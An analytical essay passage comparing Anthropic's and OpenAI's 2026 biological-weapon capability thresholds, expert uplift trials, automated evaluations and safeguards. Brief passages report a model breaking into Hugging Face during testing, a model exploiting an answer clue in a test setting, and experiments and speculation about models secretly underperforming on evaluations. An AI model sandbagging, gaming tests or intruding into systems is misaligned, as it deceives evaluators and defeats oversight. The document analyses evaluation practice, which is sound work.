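That last reason sets a higher bar than the threshold then in force, which only required a model to help significantly. A research assistant can help a team significantly without being able to replace its leading scientist. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic's staff were already using something like the substitution test months before it entered the policy. According to the summary, the company justified this by saying that CB-2 "would be meaningless if it were synonymous with CB-1". The concern is reasonable, because a model that helps science graduates with known weapons will often be of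 some use to a team of biologists too. Under a loose reading of "significantly help", a model could therefore cross both thresholds at almost the same time.

### Mythos 5 helps experts but stays below CB-2

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 gives vetted users access to abilities that Fable 5 blocks. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

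According to the weapons chapter, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", though not in most. It placed the model "near the border" of the threshold.

The company relied mainly on tests with people.

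| Test | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise with a beneficial goal | six pairs, each a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in language models; three of the biologists were experts in the subject | two of the three pairs without a subject expert beat all three pairs with one |
| Biological attack-planning trial | five teams of three: a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | moderate to high help at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
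| Chemical planning trial | ten chemists with doctorates, seven with the model and three with only the internet | moderate help overall |
| Questioning by specialists | biology and chemistry experts, including a panel from Deloitte | help often comparable to a specialist's; the strongest model they had evaluated |

Anthropic considered the beneficial exercise its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed CB-2. The pairs had 16 hours, or two working days, to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Independent graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. That average implies the model made the work about 36 times as fast, but no pair worked without the model to check the estimate.

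The comparison between generalists and specialists is close to the question in the threshold, because it tests whether a model makes up for missing expertise. Anthropic thought the result suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But there were only six pairs, and a random ranking would have put those without a subject expert in the top two places one time in five. The exercise also can't show that the specialists would have won without AI, since they may have had no advantage on this task even then.

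Anthropic also used automated tests. On a biological sequence design task set by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos 5's average score beat those of at least three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. On a second task, predicting how harmless modified viruses would behave, Mythos 5 stayed accurate when given misleading training data, while earlier models did worse. Anthropic had previously treated that failure as a sign of poor judgement, so it counted the improvement as evidence that the model had crossed CB-2.

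### Anthropic's case against crossing

Anthropic gave most weight to two limitations. Mythos 5 was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and people needed their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from its guesses. It also had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes carried out a plan after identifying flaws in it, gave overly optimistic timelines, and did not account for how small errors add up over a long project.

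These limitations matter under the May wording because a leading specialist is valuable largely for recognizing which approach will fail before a team spends a year on it. If the model can't do this, the team still needs the specialist. But the finding that the model could replace experts in a few areas makes this conclusion less certain. A team may lack only one kind of expertise, and whether the model has crossed the threshold then depends on whether it matches experts in that area. Anthropic did not say which areas it meant.

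The company added that AI systems tend to do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, and that people need a lot of scientific skill and experience with language models to get the best from them. The second point would be strong if the attacker were a science graduate, but it is weaker for CB-2, where the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and PhD graduates that could hire someone who is good at using models. Anthropic put such people on the teams in its own trials.

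Anthropic also could not build the model's designs, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. The model could be more or less dangerous than it appears.

Anthropic handled uncertainty differently at the lower threshold, CB-1. It wrote that it was hard to say "with full confidence" whether any model passes CB-1, and that it would treat Mythos 5 as having passed unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. The automated results gave this some support. Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91% on two long virology tasks where 80% was the mark for notable ability, and 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic therefore counted a doubtful case as crossing the threshold for science graduates but not the one for well-resourced teams, where the possible harm is greater. It partly made up for this by adding safeguards anyway.

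### Would the February wording have given another answer?

The system card assesses Mythos 5 only against the May wording. The comparison below, which takes the February threshold part by part, is therefore an inference from what Anthropic wrote about the model.

| Part of the February threshold | Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 without safeguards | Probably met? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | helps "well-resourced threat actors" and expert teams | yes |
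| Significant help | "can significantly uplift" them | yes |
| Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | moderate to high help at most stages of a plan | probably |
| A novel weapon | can probably speed up work on novel biological weapons | yes |
| Possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | no estimate for this model | unclear |

Under the plain meaning of the February wording, whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold depends on the scale of harm. According to thezvi's account of the August Risk Report, Anthropic expected that an attack with a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If Anthropic had such weapons in mind when it described Mythos 5 in June, the model also met this last condition and would have been above the threshold.

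The main reason to doubt this is how Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview. Its staff seem to have read "significantly help" strictly, and Mythos 5 shared several of the older model's weaknesses, including a tendency toward complicated designs. They might have reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 under either wording. But that conclusion would have been harder to defend under "significantly help", because Anthropic would have had to publish a finding that the model could significantly uplift these actors next to a finding that it could not significantly help them.

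thezvi believed that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" for Mythos 5 while talking about ideation and strategic judgement. He accepted that a company must sometimes relax its rules when it learns more, but he wanted a much higher bar for doing so just before a release. He no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed if the model is obviously dangerous. He thought Anthropic had taken the danger very seriously in the safeguards it applied.

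The timing partly supports the criticism. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in-house before releasing it, so it probably knew something about the model's biological abilities when it rewrote the threshold. In May 2025, it had also relaxed its security standard for insiders eight days before that standard first applied to a model. But Anthropic also lowered the required harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It would have had no reason to do that if it had only wanted to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold.

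The substitution test describes one danger more clearly than anything in the February wording. Anthropic could have added it as a separate threshold and kept the earlier one for models that greatly help teams without replacing anyone. Instead, it dropped the earlier threshold, which left its policy without one for the kind of help it said Mythos 5 could give.

### From ASL-4 to wider ASL-3 protections

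Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses the upper threshold, and this change dates from February.

| Consequence | CBRN-4, version 2.1 | Novel weapons, version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified | protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses |
| Protection against theft | ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-level attackers | at least ASL-3 in the company's own plan; roughly SL4 in its advice to the industry |
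| If the safeguards are not ready | a commitment not to train or deploy the model | no commitment to delay that depends on this threshold |
| Advice to governments | none | study the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommend ways to detect and respond to them |

Anthropic's announcement of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments that required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that versions 1.0 to 2.2 also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

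Anthropic's reason for giving this up was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not follow the industry recommendations alone. Version 2.1 had already allowed weaker safeguards if other developers' models posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 made the distinction between company plans and industry recommendations part of the ordinary rules.

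Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could cross CB-2 without meeting that definition, and Anthropic would then have no commitment to delay it. Since version 3.1, published on 2 April, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may choose to pause in other cases.

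Anthropic probably could not have released Mythos 5 under its old rules. Version 2.1 put the burden of proof on staff who wanted to clear a model, and they would have had trouble clearing one near the threshold, at least if the threshold resembled the one from May. Without clearance, Anthropic would have needed security against state-level thieves. In June it wrote that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of getting at the unguarded biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights, so it did not have that level of security.

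Under version 3.3 the finding made much less practical difference. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 had not crossed CB-2 but still applied wider protections to it, which are the main thing its own plan requires for a model that has crossed. Risk Reports must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the standard Anthropic recommends to the industry for that threshold. The finding let Anthropic avoid the second question. For CB-2, the standard is a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, even by stealing the model. Anthropic's sentence about state thieves suggests that it would have struggled to make that argument, but it published the sentence anyway, so the public did learn about the weakness.

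### Safeguards for a different attacker

For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers against advanced biological research in general to its narrow ASL-3 classifiers. When one of the new classifiers blocks a request, the latest Claude Opus model answers instead, or the request fails if a developer has not chosen that option. Vetted users with beneficial projects can apply for access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5.

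Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was guarding against a more capable attacker. A novice who wants a known weapon will probably have to ask for things that look dangerous, but an expert team can divide its project into questions that any research laboratory might ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks "look like ordinary research pursuits". According to the system card, Anthropic also prioritized catching as much as possible so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

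Legitimate biologists have to use a weaker model or go through vetting. Vetting is also a weak filter against the kind of team the threshold describes, because that team's credentials would look much like those of the scientists the program is for.

In the same article, Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and warned that frontier AI could speed them up. Anthropic had removed states from the threshold's wording in February but was still designing safeguards with them in mind.

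### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. Version 3.4 was in force by then, and none of its five changes concerned weapons. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts the threshold refers to. It rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, but stressed its uncertainty about novel ones.

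The report also contained rough probabilities for an attack with a novel weapon, which thezvi summarised.

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor tries to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone then uses the weapon or it escapes, within a decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor over a decade. Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the total and cited other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both totals are exactly ten times the per-actor figures, so the calculation may assume about ten actors.

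thezvi thought several of the figures too low. Large states have often tried to develop such weapons, and accidental release has a history of its own. He also pointed out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. This last objection is directly relevant to CB-2. If a model moved an expert team from the bottom of Anthropic's range for success to the top, the risk from that team would rise tenfold. The model might still be below the threshold, because the team had not been missing a specialist. And a risk of 2% per decade would, in thezvi's view, already be enough to make the problem very important.

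The report also disclosed a long failure of the safeguards that Anthropic now relies on for both thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. thezvi put the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and attributed the failure to a label marking their traffic as internal. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The contractors resemble the large group of potential attackers in CB-1 more than the expert team in CB-2. But Anthropic plans to extend these same protections to a model that crosses CB-2, so a similar failure would undermine its safeguards there too.

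Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks have a related weakness. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The recommended standard for CB-2 is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, and a government institute with expert staff is a fair stand-in for such an attacker.

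Known cases of misuse reveal little about how serious these weaknesses are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. This is mildly reassuring about the most capable models, but the report describes only selected cases that Anthropic detected, and a skilled team would be the hardest kind of attacker to detect.

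### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of the tests

Anthropic also concluded that the next model in the line, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not cross CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and pointed out how much the assessment depended on labour-intensive tests. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since publishing the Claude Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May.

The results for Mythos 5 show why this could become a problem. The model had already passed the marks for notable ability on both automated tests for CB-2, which Anthropic describes as early indicators that cannot by themselves show that a model has crossed the threshold. A stronger successor will pass them too, so the company has to rely on its trials with experts. For Mythos 5, the three planning trials involved only six pairs, five teams of three and ten chemists.

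## OpenAI's biological thresholds and the new legal definitions in 2026

OpenAI has kept the biological wording of its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 but does not seem to have published a new version by early December. The High threshold still covers novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold mainly covers experts and novel threats.

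*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and its next flagship, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Neither event involved biology, so the rewrite may not change the novice and expert attackers described in the biological thresholds.

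OpenAI kept using the old text in the meantime. *Path to Astra*, which announced the cyber finding on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 version. Two days later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) restated both biological thresholds in slightly different words. It left out the comparison with the tools of 2021 and replaced the framework's "enable" with "uplift" when describing what a model can do for an expert. A model can make an expert faster without enabling her to do anything new, so read literally, the system card sets a lower bar for Critical. OpenAI probably meant the new wording as a paraphrase.

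### One rating for every main model

OpenAI gave the same biological and chemical rating to each of these releases.

| Model | Date in 2026 | OpenAI's description of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | by July | "treating" all three as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated versions | August | "treating" both as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October | High |
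| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | "meet" the High threshold |

The description of GPT-6.2 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its choice of verb is weak evidence that anything changed in November. The description sounds like a finding that the models can help novices, whereas the earlier ratings were, or could have been, precautions. But OpenAI also wrote in the summary of its GPT-6 Astra assessment that the model "reaches" High, and explained only in the detailed section that it was being cautious.

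OpenAI based the September rating mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge, with marks that come from the scores of human experts.

| Test | Mark for High | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
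| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks the last two in the table may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. It is considering retiring them. Without those two, Astra would have passed one test and failed one.

The result for tacit knowledge also depends heavily on how OpenAI counts refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6, the restricted biology model, offers a check. According to Infobae, it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, but it refused only 9.4% of the questions on this test, while Astra refused 29.2%. The true ability of the shared weights on this test is therefore probably between GPT-Rosalind-6's scores before and after the adjustment for refusals, 78.3% and 85.0%. If so, Astra's unadjusted score understated that ability by about 15 points or more, and its adjusted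 score overstated it by at least 5. The test has 60 questions, so GPT-Rosalind-6 was one right answer short of the mark before the adjustment.

All four tests measure the model's knowledge rather than what a novice can do with it. OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its conclusion. The Boston trial's null result is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### After High stops separating releases

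The novice threshold still requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards, but it no longer distinguishes between the company's main releases. In August, OpenAI made a model rated High the default for free ChatGPT users, and in October it gave the same rating to a model that only approved organisations can use.

The rating also doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. When only an occasional model was rated High, this objection mainly concerned where the threshold lay. Now that High ratings are more common, successive models could go from enabling 0.01% of novices to enabling all of them without any change in rating.

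Releases now differ in what the model refuses and who may use it. To get GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who has access. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Infobae reported that a qualified person must review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or major decisions. OpenAI's threshold describes the people a model could make dangerous, and these access rules in effect add a description of the people the company trusts with it.

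Critical becomes the next threshold that could change how OpenAI treats a model, much as CBRN-4 became the next one for Anthropic once ASL-3 covered most of its main models. OpenAI has no level between High and Critical, so a future model that greatly helps experts with known threats will still be High, and the framework will not require anything more.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. The same requirement applies to cyberattacks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections after finding that it was Critical in that category. A Critical rating for biology would therefore not necessarily prevent a model's public release.

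### Four tests for the expert threshold

OpenAI argues that a model would have to overcome several obstacles to reach the Critical threshold, including coming up with creative ideas and designing a new pathogen. To test design, OpenAI asks the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, that relate to dangerous work but are not themselves a threat. OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on these fairly narrow problems probably cannot do the harder, more open-ended work of designing a novel threat.

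| What the model predicts | Mark for Critical | GPT-6 Astra | Version trained not to refuse | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.600 | 0.528 | not given | 0.529 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Interactions between viruses and host proteins | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | not given |

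Astra missed all four marks, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The tests have some strengths. A model cannot look up unpublished results, and the scores of the version trained not to refuse suggest that refusals did not lower Astra's scores.

OpenAI had introduced three of the four tests for this assessment and was retiring two older ones. It replaced one of the older tests partly because some earlier versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in the name of a setting on the test computer. The switch did not change the outcome, since Astra also scored far below the marks on both retired tests.

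OpenAI based the marks for the three new tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called them preliminary and expects to change both the methods and the marks as it learns more.

A larger problem is that the model took these tests alone, while the threshold is about an expert who has a model. An expert may already have design skills or specialist software, and may want help with planning or experiments that keep failing. Astra scored above the mark on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting even without counting refusals, so it might help an expert a good deal in ways that the design tests cannot detect. A trial with people, like those Anthropic ran for CB-2, would have tested the threshold more directly, though it might not have changed the conclusion.

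### Ideas and automated laboratories

In September, OpenAI had named creative ideas as an obstacle but had not included them in its four tests. According to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), it tried to fill this gap for GPT-6.2 Astra by having two leading experts in pandemic science test whether a version without safeguards would come up with ideas for new threats. The experts found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

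The exercise doesn't match either of OpenAI's thresholds. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker "lacking specialized knowledge" who was looking for ideas. The High threshold covers such attackers, but only when they want a known threat, and the Critical threshold covers experts. If the model had produced good ideas, that would have been a serious warning, because it could presumably have given them to an expert too. Its failure is less informative, because an expert who knows what to ask and can build on a half-formed suggestion may get more out of it.

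The Critical threshold also covers a model that can do all the work itself. Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out in a simulation. The simulated project used harmless organisms and a well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. thezvi reports that Sequitur found large improvements, whereas OpenAI's own Critical tests showed only small progress since GPT-6 Astra.

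SecureBio's results were closer to OpenAI's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological ability. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. These results don't necessarily conflict with Sequitur's, since answering questions and running a long project are different skills.

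thezvi suspected another explanation, which was that the model had recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not. He doubted that it belonged at Critical but was not confident of this. His explanation is a guess, and weak scores on hard tests don't need a special cause. But OpenAI could not easily rule it out. In earlier experiments it had told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in secret, and it concluded that if the model ever tried this, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Those experiments showed that the model was able to hide its ability, not that it wanted to. This matters more for Critical than for High, because low scores are the main reason for leaving a model below Critical.

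OpenAI seems to expect to reach the level eventually. thezvi quotes a passage from the GPT-6.2 system card in which the company says it is "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold", and he takes the passage to be about biology. OpenAI was working out four scenarios in more detail to guide its safeguards.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators that addresses two sets of rules. One is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The other is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the Code, the document is only the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework.

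The document has three tiers for CBRN risk.

| Tier | Whom the model helps | With what | Level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no particular actor, or experts | little more than public information, or "minor uplift" | below High |
| 2 | novices with "a basic relevant technical background" | known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High |
| 3, first condition | an expert | a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical |
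| 3, second condition | no human needed, once the model has tools and equipment | a regulated or novel biological threat | Critical |

OpenAI took the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 almost word for word from the *Preparedness Framework*. Tier 1, the lowest, is new. It covers the expert with a known threat, who was the attacker in the old Medium level that OpenAI abolished in 2025. It also covers people who learn nothing they could not have found with a search engine.

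Tier 1's full wording is that the model "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". "Minor" may or may not also apply to "lowers barriers". If it does, a model that gives experts major help with known threats fits none of the tiers, because the help is too great for Tier 1 and the threat isn't novel enough for Tier 3. If it doesn't, even major help of this kind stays in Tier 1. OpenAI's examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which suggests that Tier 1 covers fairly substantial help.

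The upper tiers leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, despite the heading "CBRN". OpenAI gives much the same reasons as in 2025 and promises further research. It lists all four kinds of weapon among the risks the document covers, so it has accepted radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk category without defining when a model becomes dangerous in either area.

OpenAI's new document also covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does. A risk qualifies if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The financial figure is at least a hundred times lower than the framework's, but OpenAI did not change the two higher definitions of the attacker. The new document covers a trained chemist who could kill 60 people with a known weapon, but a model that made his work somewhat easier would still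 be in the lowest tier.

### A kind of help or a kind of person

The laws describe the danger differently from the companies. SB 53 refers to a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, and the law does not specify who receives it, so help to either a student or a professor would count.

The EU Code refers to malicious actors, a term that defines attackers by their intent without specifying their skill or money. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for these actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. OpenAI's description of CBRN risk follows this wording closely. Lowering barriers mostly concerns novices, as OpenAI's High threshold does, while increasing impact mostly concerns people who are already capable, as its Critical threshold does. The Code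 also covers accidents, which involve no attacker.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. That version does not specify an attacker or a level of help. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

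If a model gives expert-level help to a biologist working alone on a known weapon, that help fits California's description of the danger. It may also fit the EU's, if it makes her attack much easier or more deadly. But under OpenAI's definitions, the same help would not make the model High or put it in Tier 2, because she is not a novice.

This does not mean that OpenAI is breaking either set of rules, since both let developers set their own thresholds for the risks they describe. But a company that assesses a model only against the attackers it has defined could miss a danger that the law describes. In the legal document, OpenAI commits to considering the scale and probability of harm as well as the tiers. It would have to rely on that broader assessment to identify the biologist's case.

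"Expert-level" could leave out a model that gives a novice only competent help, like that of a good laboratory technician, even if the novice needs nothing more. OpenAI's novice threshold would count such help if it enabled the person to create a known threat. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 narrow the gap between the two standards a little, because they describe information similar to what someone would get by talking to a subject matter expert.

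### The dispute over separate documents

When OpenAI (2026) published the new legal document, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal document applies parts of that approach to specific obligations. In that document, OpenAI added that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal definitions, does not depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. OpenAI wants to be able to change the framework as the science develops.

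OpenAI has reasonable grounds for keeping some rules in separate documents. The legal document mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. A single document would have to specify at each point which models and duties it was referring to.

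Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework, while Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so. The GovAI researcher who reviewed *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's choice and wrote that the split at the other two companies was unnecessary. The reviewer also found that version 3.1 made it easier to understand how Google carries out some of its legal obligations. This supports the objection by suggesting that one document can serve both purposes.

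For biological weapons, OpenAI has so far avoided the most obvious problem by copying its definitions of novice and expert from one document to the other. The legal document should also make changes to these definitions easier to follow, because OpenAI promises to publish a log of material updates within 30 days, with a justification for each, and to review the document at least once a year. When OpenAI moved attackers between levels in April 2025, it did not mention the moves in its change log. If it moved attackers between the legal document's tiers, and the change counted as material, it would have to give a reason.

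The promise covers only the legal document, but in August OpenAI announced a rewrite of the other one. If the company redefines the novice or the expert there without changing the tiers, it will have two definitions of the same attacker, and a model could be High under one document and still in Tier 1 under the other.
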